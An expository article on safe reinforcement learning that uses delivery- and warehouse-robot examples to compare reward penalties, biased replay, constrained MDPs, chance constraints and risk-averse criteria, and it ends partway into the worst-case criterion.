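# Safe reinforcement learning: how safety is defined, and whether changing the reward or the sampling can enforce it

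## What a learning agent optimises and where a safety requirement can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. Engineers use the method for games, robots and vehicles, among other things. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some kind of harm within bounds. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) state the goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment. These two requirements conflict whenever the behaviour with the highest reward gets some of that reward by taking a risk.

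Take a delivery robot that can reach its destination by two routes. The shortcut pays 10 and ends in a crash with probability 0.10. The detour pays 6 and ends in a crash with probability 0.01. A crash pays −10 instead of the delivery payment. The operator requires a crash probability of at most 0.05. The expected rewards are

$$\text{shortcut: } 0.90 \times 10 + 0.10 \times (-10) = 8$$

$$\text{detour: } 0.99 \times 6 + 0.01 \times (-10) = 5.84$$

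An agent that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut every time and crashes on one delivery in ten, which is twice what the operator allows. The reward already makes a crash on the shortcut 20 points worse than a delivery, but even with that penalty the shortcut has the higher expected reward. The operator's limit of 0.05 is not part of the quantity the agent maximises.

### States, policies and returns

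The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ that give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. The model assumes that the future depends only on the current state and action. The robot's MDP has one state (at the fork, parcel loaded) and two actions, either of which ends the episode. A fuller model would include battery charge, floor conditions and foot traffic in the state. Leaving something out affects safety. If the state omits floor conditions, for example, the 0.10 is an average over wet and dry days, and a policy that meets the limit on average may be well over it on wet days.

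A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a randomised policy in effect rolls a die. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected value of the return, the sum of its rewards with later ones scaled down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

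The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 3.5. Harm is discounted at the same rate, so a crash worth −10 that lies fifty steps ahead counts as about −0.05, and the agent has almost no reason to avoid it. The robot's episode lasts a single step, so discounting does not affect it.

Learning also requires the Q-value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the Q-value when the agent acts optimally afterwards. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can behave optimally without planning ahead, by picking the action with the highest value in each state. For the robot, $Q^*$ is 8 for the shortcut and 5.84 for the detour.

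### Learning from experience, and from the same experience again

The robot does not start out knowing these numbers. Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates them from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

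The bracket is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. Suppose the robot's entry for the shortcut is 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A successful delivery raises the entry to 8.2, and a crash drops it to 6.2. Successes are nine times as common as crashes, and nine rises of 0.2 cancel one fall of 1.8, so the entry stays around 8. A route that gave a reward of exactly 8 every time and never crashed would end up with the same entry. The table records averages, so two actions with the same average have the same entry even if their worst cases are very different.

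Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and two other conditions hold. The learning rates for each state-action pair must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. This last condition is awkward for safety because the robot has to keep driving the shortcut, and keep crashing, to learn how often it crashes there. The proof covers only tables. Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways, such as in the neural networks that larger systems use.

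Experience replay reduces the number of real trials an agent needs. The agent stores each transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a buffer and applies the update to it again later. Lin (1992) named the technique in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, and was motivated partly by the risk of damage to the agent. An agent in a hostile environment gets hurt while it learns, so faster learning means fewer injuries, and it is wasteful to discard an experience that required an injury to obtain. In *Replay For Safety*, Szlak and Shamir (2021) describe a version for Q-learning. At each step the agent replays a stored transition with probability $v$, and with probability $1-v$ it acts in the environment and stores what happens. Both kinds of step use the same update rule, and the Q-table doesn't record whether a change came from a new transition or a replayed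 one.

So the choice of what to replay affects what the agent learns, even when nobody intends it to. Watkins and Dayan noted that reuse biases Q-learning towards the sample it has. An agent that replays a fixed set of transitions indefinitely learns the best actions for that set instead of for the environment. Lin gives a case in which an action brings a large penalty 80% of the time and no penalty otherwise. If the agent avoids the penalty once and trains on that experience many times, it comes to treat the action as harmless. The delivery robot could make the same mistake. It has about one chance in eight of finishing its first twenty shortcut runs without a crash, and replaying only those twenty runs would push the shortcut's entry to 10.

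### Four places for a safety requirement

In the learning loop, the policy selects an action, and the action produces a reward and a new state, which pass through the buffer and update the table. A designer can impose a safety requirement at four points in this loop.

The reward is the most familiar. The designer defines a cost $c(s,a)$, a separate signal that records harm, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The agent then learns from the penalised reward

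$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

where the penalty weight $\lambda$ says how many points of reward one unit of cost is worth. The learning algorithm stays as it was, and much of the appeal lies there. What the designer has to supply is $\lambda$, and the operator's requirement does not come in that currency. It says 0.05.

A safety requirement can also enter through the data sampled for updates. Since the table is updated in the same way from new and replayed transitions, Szlak and Shamir propose replaying bad outcomes more often than they occur, so that the agent learns as if risky actions went wrong more often than they do. Their method does not change the optimisation criterion or use expert knowledge of the task. As far as they know, nobody had previously biased replay to change the character of the learned policy; earlier work on replay sampling aimed for faster learning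 or higher reward.

A designer can also restrict the set of policies. The agent then maximises the ordinary return over only the feasible policies, which are those that satisfy every stated constraint. For the robot, these are the policies with a crash probability of at most 0.05. The designer can use the operator's limit directly, without converting it into points. But the learner has to estimate the crash probability of each policy it considers as well as its return, and it needs an algorithm built for constrained problems.

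The last place a safety requirement can enter is between the agent's decision and its action, where a separate component called an action filter blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a car whose filter keeps it at a minimum distance from other vehicles at every step, whatever the learned policy proposes. A filter's usefulness depends on what it can detect. If it bans the shortcut entirely, the robot always takes the detour and earns 5.84. A filter with a sensor that could detect an obstruction on the shortcut beforehand might allow most shortcut runs.

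Surveys usually divide the field more coarsely. Szlak and Shamir sort earlier approaches into those that modify the optimisation criterion and those that limit exploration, and Kushwaha and colleagues report much the same division from a 2015 survey by García and Fernández. This division counts both penalties and constraints as changes to the criterion, but the difference between them matters a good deal to anyone who has to meet a numerical safety limit such as 0.05.

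### What it means to enforce a requirement

Changing the reward or the sampling is easy to implement because it leaves the learning algorithm in place. Whether it is enough depends on what the operator wants. An intervention *enforces* a definition of safety when every policy optimal in the altered learning problem satisfies that definition in the real environment.

That is a much stronger property than making safe behaviour more likely. Suppose the designer changes the reward for a crash from −10 to −20. The shortcut is now worth 7 and the detour 5.74, so the gap narrows from 2.16 to 1.26. Many agents choose at random while they learn, favouring actions with higher values. Under one common rule, which picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, the robot's use of the shortcut falls from about 90% to about 78%, and its crash probability from 0.091 to 0.080. A plot of crashes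 during training would show this improvement. But the optimal policy in the altered problem is still to take the shortcut every time, so once the agent stops choosing at random, it crashes at a rate of 0.10, as before.

The definition includes "every" because a learning problem can have several optimal policies and an algorithm may return any of them, so if one is unsafe, the designer is relying on luck. It includes "in the real environment" because an intervention may work by distorting the agent's picture of the world, and a policy that looks safe under the distorted crash rates will still crash at the true rates. Enforcement is also always relative to a definition of safety. Banning the shortcut enforces the limit of 0.05 but not "never crash", since the detour crashes once in a hundred deliveries.

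The definition also applies only to optimal policies, and a training run that stops early may produce a policy that isn't optimal. It doesn't cover harm during training either. In a standard textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs right along the edge and is safe for an agent that follows it exactly. But while the agent is learning, it picks its move at random one time in ten, so it keeps falling off.

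### The best policy within the limit

What should the robot do, then? Always taking the detour is feasible, but it leaves most of the allowance unused, with a crash probability of 0.01 against a limit of 0.05. Let the robot take the shortcut with probability $p$ and the detour otherwise. Its crash probability is

$$0.10\,p + 0.01\,(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.09\,p$$

which stays within 0.05 as long as $p \le 4/9$. Its expected reward is $5.84 + 2.16\,p$, which rises with $p$, so the best feasible choice is $p = 4/9$, for an expected reward of 6.80.

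| Policy | Crash probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the shortcut | 0.10 | 8.00 |
| Shortcut with probability 4/9 | 0.05 | 6.80 |
| Always the detour | 0.01 | 5.84 |

An ordinary MDP never requires this sort of mixing. If the shortcut is worth $A$ and the detour $B$, the expected reward is $pA + (1-p)B$. This is linear in $p$, so it is highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, unless $A = B$, in which case every value of $p$ does equally well. So no choice of fixed rewards makes 4/9 the single best answer. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows more generally that a class of goals that includes constrained MDPs cannot be expressed as a stationary reward, one that depends only on state and action and stays the same over time.

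Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomised policies in connection with several constraints at once, but the robot needs to randomise with only one. So does the agent in a two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on how far constrained problems reduce to ordinary ones. The example also shows that the best policy can depend on where the agent tends to start, and the same is true of the robot. Suppose half of its jobs lie in a corridor where it cannot crash, and the operator applies the limit to all jobs together. The robot can then take the shortcut on every remaining job, because half of 0.10 is 0.05. Its behaviour at the fork becomes more dangerous only because its other jobs have changed.

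It is also hard to persuade people to accept randomised decisions. The blog post mentions websites and autonomous driving, where such decisions raise questions of accountability and explanation that recording the random seed does not settle. With a deterministic rule, the robot loses 0.96 per delivery, the difference between 6.80 and 5.84. In larger problems the loss can be far greater, and even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The robot could avoid the loss without randomising by following a timetable with four shortcuts in every nine deliveries, which has the same average crash rate. It would then have to keep count of its deliveries.

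The robot still crashes with probability 0.10 on each trip down the shortcut, whether it chooses the route by dice or by timetable. The 0.05 is only an average over both routes. If the operator meant that no delivery may carry a risk above 0.05 once the robot has chosen its route, the robot can never take the shortcut.

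## Stating safety as a constraint

The operator's limit of 0.05 could be read in two ways, and the robot's best policy was different for each. Researchers have defined safety in many other ways. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) sorted the criteria that change what the agent optimises into four groups. A worst-case criterion ranks policies by their worst possible return. A risk-sensitive criterion weighs expected return against a measure of risk, such as variance. A constrained criterion maximises expected return subject to limits on other quantities. The fourth group consists of measures from finance, such as value at risk.

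The constrained group is broad. One constraint requires the agent to remain able to return to its starting state, which a crashed helicopter can't do. A tax collection system for New York State used legal, business and resource constraints. García and Fernández saw three drawbacks to the approach: the threshold is hard to choose, a constraint doesn't prevent fatal consequences in the short term, and a limit on the return or its variance poorly captures the risk in most dangerous tasks. The third objection doesn't apply when the limit is on a separate cost signal, which is how most of the field now states the constraint, but the other two still do.

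### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost signals whose totals must stay within stated limits. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. With costs $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and limits $d_1, \dots, d_m$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

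The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over everything random when the agent follows $\pi$: the starting state, the policy's own dice and the environment.

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can solve a small CMDP exactly. The trick is to search over visit frequencies instead of policies. Let $x(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Return and cost are both linear in $x$, so the CMDP becomes a linear program:

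$$\max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \le d_i$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a') \ \text{ for every } s$$

The last line sets the visits to $s$ equal to the episodes that start there, with probability $\mu(s)$, plus the discounted arrivals from other steps. The solution gives the policy $\pi(a|s) = x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. For the delivery robot, the program has two unknowns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which sum to 1. It maximises $8x_1 + 5.84x_2$ subject to $0.10x_1 + 0.01x_2 \le 0.05$. The solution is $x_1 = 4/9$ and $x_2 = 5/9$, as found earlier.

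Kushwaha and colleagues multiply the visit frequencies by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to 1, but they don't multiply the limits $d_i$ by the same factor, as they should. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an implementation that follows them makes every limit a hundred times looser than the operator intended.

A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, and its state space is often too large for a linear program. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave this as a main reason CMDPs had not been very popular in reinforcement learning. CMDPs are now the standard formulation. *SGPC* (2026), which learns from stored experience, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns from a fixed dataset, both still limit expected total cost.

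### Why the best policy may have to randomise

This linear program has an optimum at a corner of its feasible region. Without cost limits, every corner of the region of visit frequencies corresponds to a deterministic policy, so an ordinary MDP never needs a randomized policy. A cost limit slices through the region and creates new corners partway along the old edges. Each new corner is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of its edge. In the robot's case, the whole region is one edge, from "always the shortcut" to "always the detour", and the limit cuts it at 4/9.

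Optimal policies under constraints need little mixing. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, proved that $J$ constraints require a mixture of at most $J+1$ deterministic policies when costs are nonnegative and undiscounted. For long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) lowers this count by including only independent constraints that hold with equality at the optimum. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, showed that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one, so an agent with one cost limit needs to randomize in at most one state, even if there are a million states.

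Some operators need a deterministic policy. Finding the best one exactly is intractable in general, but *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds near-optimal ones in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in the inverse of the tolerated error.

An agent can mix policies by choosing an action at random each time it reaches the state in question, or by choosing one deterministic policy at random before each episode and following it throughout. Both methods can produce the same visit frequencies, and so the same expected cost. But if one of the two policies is unsafe, choosing before the episode concentrates the harm in a few episodes.

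### What each constraint permits

A CMDP does not capture that difference, but some other definitions of safety do. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven formulations, and comparing two policies with the same average cost shows how much the formulations differ.

A warehouse robot makes runs of 100 steps, and each step it spends in a staff walkway has a cost of 1. Under the *steady* policy, it spends one step of every run in the walkway, at step 50. Under the *erratic* policy, it stays out of the walkway in 99 of every 100 runs and spends all 100 steps there in the other run. Without discounting, both policies have an average cost of 1 per run.

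| Constraint, with an example limit | Steady: cost 1 in every run | Erratic: cost 100 in one run of a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 1 | Allowed (1) | Allowed (1) |
| Expected visits to unsafe states at most 1 | Allowed (1) | Allowed (1) |
| Joint chance constraint: probability of any unsafe visit at most 0.05 | Banned (1) | Allowed (0.01) |
| Expected cost at each step at most 0.01 | Banned (1 at step 50) | Allowed (0.01 at every step) |
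| Total cost almost surely at most 1 | Allowed | Banned |
| Cost at each step almost surely at most 0.5 | Banned | Banned |
| Cost at each step almost surely within a varying limit: 1 at step 50, 0 otherwise | Allowed | Banned |

"Almost surely" means with probability 1. Expected total cost and expected visits are equal here because the cost is 1 in the walkway and 0 elsewhere. An operator who uses either measure will accept both policies, and the learning algorithm may return whichever earns more reward.

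The joint chance constraint limits the share of runs with any incident, however long the incident lasts, so it bans the steady policy and allows the erratic one. The limit on expected cost at each step has the same effect in this example because it averages over runs separately at each step, which gives the erratic policy an expected cost of only 0.01 per step despite its hundred bad steps. A steady policy that crossed at a random step instead of step 50 would also meet this limit.

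An almost-sure limit on total cost gives the opposite result, since a single run with cost 100 breaks it. A fixed almost-sure limit at each step caps the cost of any one step but not how often costly steps occur. If the cost is always 0 or 1, a limit below 1 closes the walkway entirely and a limit of 1 bans nothing. A per-step limit makes more sense for graded quantities such as motor torque or a drug dose, where one excess can do the damage. Varying limits suit rules that change along the way, such as speed limits on a road, an example from Wachi and colleagues.

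None of the seven expresses what many operators would probably want for the walkway, which is a total cost of at most 1 in nearly every run. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study this requirement:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

With $d = 1$, $\delta = 0.005$ and no discounting, the steady policy satisfies the constraint and the erratic one does not. With $\delta = 0.05$, both satisfy it.

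A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies every constraint described so far. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead constrains the probability that the agent reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states on the way, so staying in the dock counts as a failure.

### From expected visits to a probability

Some of these constraints imply others. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Applied to unsafe states, it gives

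$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \le \sum_t \Pr(s_t \text{ unsafe}) = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps per run to 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of runs contain an unsafe step. Wachi and colleagues state the result for limits on expected cost at each step, but their proof establishes it for limits on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, without discounting.

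The converse fails, because the erratic policy has an incident in only 1% of runs but averages one unsafe step per run, a difference of a factor of 100. A limit on expected visits is therefore stricter than necessary as a substitute for a chance constraint when incidents last several steps. If each incident takes ten steps, a limit of 0.05 expected unsafe steps per run allows incidents in only 0.5% of runs, and the agent gives up reward to be ten times safer than the operator's 5% limit requires.

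The two sides are equal when no run can contain more than one unsafe step, as with a crash that ends the episode. A designer can get the same equality by adding a flag to the state that records whether the robot has already entered the walkway, and assigning a cost of 1 to the first entry only. The expected undiscounted cost then equals the probability of an incident, so the chance constraint, which Wachi and colleagues call quite challenging to solve directly, becomes an ordinary CMDP limit. The flag also shows a weakness of the chance constraint. Unsafe steps after the first add no cost, so if the walkway is the faster route, the best policy after entering it is to stay there for the rest of the run.

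Discounting weakens the bound, because a late visit counts for less than 1. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the correction. Suppose the designer divides an intended incident probability $\delta$ evenly over $n$ steps and limits the discounted total accordingly. The true probability can then be as high as $\delta\kappa$, where

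$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{-k}$$

For 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa$ is about 1.71, so an intended bound of 0.05 guarantees only 0.086. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot that makes 500 decisions in a ten-second episode. With that many steps and the same $\gamma$, $\kappa$ is about 30 and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Dividing $\delta$ by $\kappa$ in advance restores the guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative. Mestres and colleagues still used a discounted cumulative cost in their experiments, because a direct chance constraint tended to stall learning.

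### Carrying the remaining budget

Total costs and costs at each step look like different kinds of requirement, but a running account connects them. Let $b_t$ be the budget that remains before step $t$. It starts at the limit, $b_0 = d$, and after each step it becomes

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

If costs are never negative, the discounted total stays within $d$ exactly when $c_t \le b_t$ at every step. The limit on the whole run has become a limit on each action. (Wachi and colleagues' statement of this lemma leaves the current step out of the sum, although their proof includes it.)

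Dividing by $\gamma$ makes unused budget grow, because later costs count for less. With a discounted limit of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the warehouse robot can cross the walkway only once at the beginning of a run. If it waits until step 70, its budget grows to about 2.02, enough for two consecutive steps there. An operator who meant "once per run" should not discount the cost.

For the agent to obey the rule, $b_t$ has to be part of the state, since a policy based only on the robot's position would act the same whether or not any allowance remained. Sauté RL (2022) adds this variable to the state and then changes the reward. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) also treats a total budget as a condition on the remaining budget in each state. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) converts in the other direction, starting from limits on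 the running total after every step and recovering a limit on the final total by making all the earlier limits too loose to matter.

Wachi and colleagues go further and claim in their Lemma 2 that any limit on expected total cost can be transformed into limits on expected cost at each step. By their definition, this requires step limits that allow exactly the same policies as the limit on total cost. Their proof sets the limit at step $t$ to $\mathbb{E}_\pi[b_t]$, the average budget the policy has left at that step. The resulting condition is correct for any one policy, but the limit changes with the policy, whereas the step-limit problem they define has fixed limits.

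A small example shows that no fixed limits at each step can replace a limit on the expected total. Suppose the robot meets the walkway twice in a run, and each crossing costs 1. It crosses with probability $p$ the first time and $q$ the second, and its state the second time doesn't record what it did the first time. An expected total of at most 1 means $p + q \le 1$, which is a triangle on a graph of $p$ against $q$. Limits at each step restrict $p$ and $q$ separately, so they allow only a rectangle. A rectangle that includes both "always cross first, never second" and "never first, always second" also includes "always cross both times", whose total cost of 2 exceeds the limit.

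The survey's claim that limits on expected cost at each step are the more general formulation rests on this lemma, so it fails for fixed limits. Measuring the average remaining budget under the current policy and then fixing the limits at those values causes the same problem. Under "never first, always second", the robot reaches both crossings with its full budget of 1, so the limits are fixed at 1 and 1, and a retrained policy could cross both times. Carrying the accumulated cost in the state and limiting its expected value at the last step fixes this. Step limits that add up to the total budget are also safe, but they rule out some policies that the total budget would allow.

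The two crossings also show why chance constraints are harder to optimise. The probability that the robot exceeds a total of 1 is $pq$, which is zero for both "always first, never second" and "never first, always second". Averaging the two policies crossing by crossing gives $p = q = 1/2$, which raises the probability to 1/4 while the expected total stays at 1. The average of two safe policies can therefore be unsafe, so the set of safe policies is not convex and the linear program no longer applies directly. A robot that tracks its remaining budget avoids the problem because it can skip the second crossing whenever it has used the first.

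Lu and Yi build their method on this idea. They compute a table of the probability that the budget will run out for each state, remaining budget and time. Each entry is an average of entries one step later. They round the initial budget down and every charge up, so rounding can overstate a policy's risk but never understate it. They use the same samples from the environment to check every candidate policy. Certifying a policy close to the limit still takes many samples, because one term in the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the safety margin. Their result also assumes access to a solver for the planning problem, and they don't claim that such a solver runs efficiently.

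When a limit applies at every step, an agent must avoid states that are still safe but lead inevitably to a violation, and tracking past costs doesn't identify those states. Yu and colleagues object that expected total cost averages the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory, whereas a car must keep its distance at every moment. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the crash. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish safe states from the feasible set, the states from which some policy can stay safe indefinitely. An agent with an almost-sure limit has to learn to stay inside this smaller set.

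### Safe after training, or safe throughout

Every constraint so far describes one fixed policy, but a learning agent follows hundreds or thousands of policies before it settles on one. García and Fernández defined the field with the phrase "learning and/or deployment", which leaves open whether the earlier policies must also be safe. Wachi and colleagues classify algorithms by whether they aim for safety during training or only after convergence. Algorithms for limits on total cost usually aim for safety after convergence, while those for almost-sure limits at each step usually aim for safety during training too. Offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, are harmless during training because the agent never acts, but the learned policy may still be unsafe when deployed.

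Researchers don't always agree on what safety guarantee an algorithm provides. Chow and colleagues say that constrained policy optimisation, a well-known method from 2017, produces policies that are safe during training. Wachi and colleagues list it as having no theoretical safety guarantee, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) places it among the methods that are safe only at convergence.

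Safety throughout training requires prior knowledge, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't rule out that its first action will be disastrous. Vignola and colleagues assume a rough model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe in every environment consistent with that model. Their algorithm samples many plausible versions of the environment and accepts only policies that meet a tightened cost limit in all of them. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car after calibrating the model on recorded drives. The car improved on its initial policy and kept its cost, the energy lost in collisions, within the limit throughout training. A version of the algorithm that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training.

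The limit in their theorem applies to the expected cost in each training episode. The erratic policy could meet such a limit at every stage of training and still spend an entire run in the walkway.

### What a specifier has to decide

Someone who writes a safety requirement has to settle five things: the event, the horizon, the threshold, the probability and the phase.

The cost signal determines what counts as the event. For the warehouse robot, it might be entering the walkway, entering while a person is there, or touching someone. When nobody can write the cost down, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) proposes learning both the cost function and its threshold from preferences, so any errors in the inference carry over into the safety requirement.

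The horizon of a safety constraint can change which policies are feasible. A crash probability of 0.05 per delivery means a 64% chance of at least one crash in twenty independent deliveries. If the operator of the delivery robot meant 0.05 per day, with twenty deliveries a day, the crash probability per delivery must be at most about 0.0026. Even the detour, at 0.01, exceeds that limit, so the robot has no feasible policy.

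The threshold sets how much cost is acceptable within that horizon, and the probability sets how often the agent may exceed it. Recent guarantees often contain a second probability that is easy to confuse with this one. Lu and Yi guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\zeta$ over the training samples, the returned policy exceeds its budget in at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs. With $\zeta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.005$, the overall chance of a violation in a given run could be as high as about 0.055, mostly because training may return a policy that exceeds its budget more often than $\delta$ allows. If their algorithm can't certify any policy, it returns "unresolved". *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* promises "almost-sure convergence" to locally optimal policies, but "almost-sure" describes the learning algorithm, and individual runs of the learned policy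 can still fail.

A safety constraint can apply during training, deployment or both. Vignola and colleagues guarantee that the constraint holds in all training episodes at once with confidence $1-2\delta$, where the designer picks $\delta$. Mestres and colleagues also cover training, but they bound the size of the violation instead of ruling it out. The bound depends on the bias in the learner's estimates and on the number of sampled episodes, and confidence falls with each policy update. For example, a failure chance of 0.0001 per update leaves 90% confidence after a thousand updates. They say their experiments don't meet some of the conditions for this guarantee, including the required number of episodes.

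A complete requirement for the warehouse robot might read: "In at least 99.5% of runs, the robot spends at most one of its 100 steps in the walkway. This applies to every policy used on the warehouse floor, including during training." The steady policy meets this requirement, but the erratic policy does not, even though it has the same expected cost.

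## Stating safety as aversion to risk

A limit on average cost does not distinguish the steady warehouse policy from the erratic one, and expected reward does not distinguish the delivery robot's shortcut from a route that always returns 8. A risk-averse agent prefers the certain 8. Its designer still counts harm in the reward, so a crash is a return of −10, but replaces the expected return with a quantity that gives more weight to bad returns. Howard and Matheson were the first to study MDPs this way, in 1972, according to *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

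### Penalising variance

One approach comes from portfolio theory, where investors trade average return against its variance. With $G$ as the return and $k$ as the price of variance, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - k\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G)$$

The return has a variance of 36 on the shortcut and 2.53 on the detour, so the robot switches to the detour once $k$ exceeds about 0.065.

Variance increases with returns far above the mean as well as far below it, so penalizing variance can penalize good outcomes. Suppose the return from a successful shortcut rises from 10 to 100 and a crash still returns −10. At $k = 0.1$, the shortcut's score falls from 4.4 to −19.9, although no outcome has become worse.

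A limit on variance can produce stranger policies when the agent acts over several steps. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small. In one of their examples, the agent can stop with nothing or take a first step that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, after which it chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the variance has to be zero, the best policy takes the first step and then chooses the second point only when the first step paid nothing, so the total is always 1. An agent that always took the second point would finish with 1 or 2, which is never worse, but the variance limit forbids it.

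Mannor and Tsitsiklis also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given mean without exceeding a given variance. Their proof builds an MDP around a list of whole numbers. With probability 1/2, the run ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent goes through the list and either gains or loses each number. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, so finding a zero-variance policy means splitting the list into two groups with equal sums, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Exact algorithms run in manageable time when the rewards are small whole numbers. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) described an efficient method for accumulated reward as still missing and set out to supply one.

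### Exponential utility

The exponential criterion applies a curve to the return before averaging:

$$\max_\pi\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\beta G}\big] \;=\; \max_\pi\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G) + O(\beta^2)\Big)$$

Szlak and Shamir give the expansion on the right. A negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse, and for small $\beta$ the criterion is close to a variance penalty. Unlike a variance penalty, it never lowers a policy's score when one of the policy's returns improves. The robot takes the detour once $\beta$ falls below about −0.085.

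The usual objection, made by Mihatsch and Neuneier in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), is that there is no obvious way to design an algorithm for this criterion that learns without a model of the environment. That objection has weakened now that there are versions of Q-learning for this criterion. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) uses undiscounted total rewards, which suit safety better than discounted ones because a late crash counts in full.

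The parameter $\beta$ is measured per point of reward, so an operator who converts the rewards from dollars to cents must divide $\beta$ by 100. The criterion also doesn't show which $\beta$ corresponds to a crash probability of 0.05. The designer usually can't get the same effect by editing the reward instead. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that an ordinary reward on states and actions cannot in general rank all policies the way a curved utility of the return does. They require the whole ranking to match because a learning algorithm often stops before reaching the best policy. The designer can avoid this limitation by including the total reward so far in the state and applying the curve at the end of the run.

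### Judging a policy by its worst run

A worst-case criterion ignores probabilities altogether:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{w \in \Omega^\pi} G(w)$$

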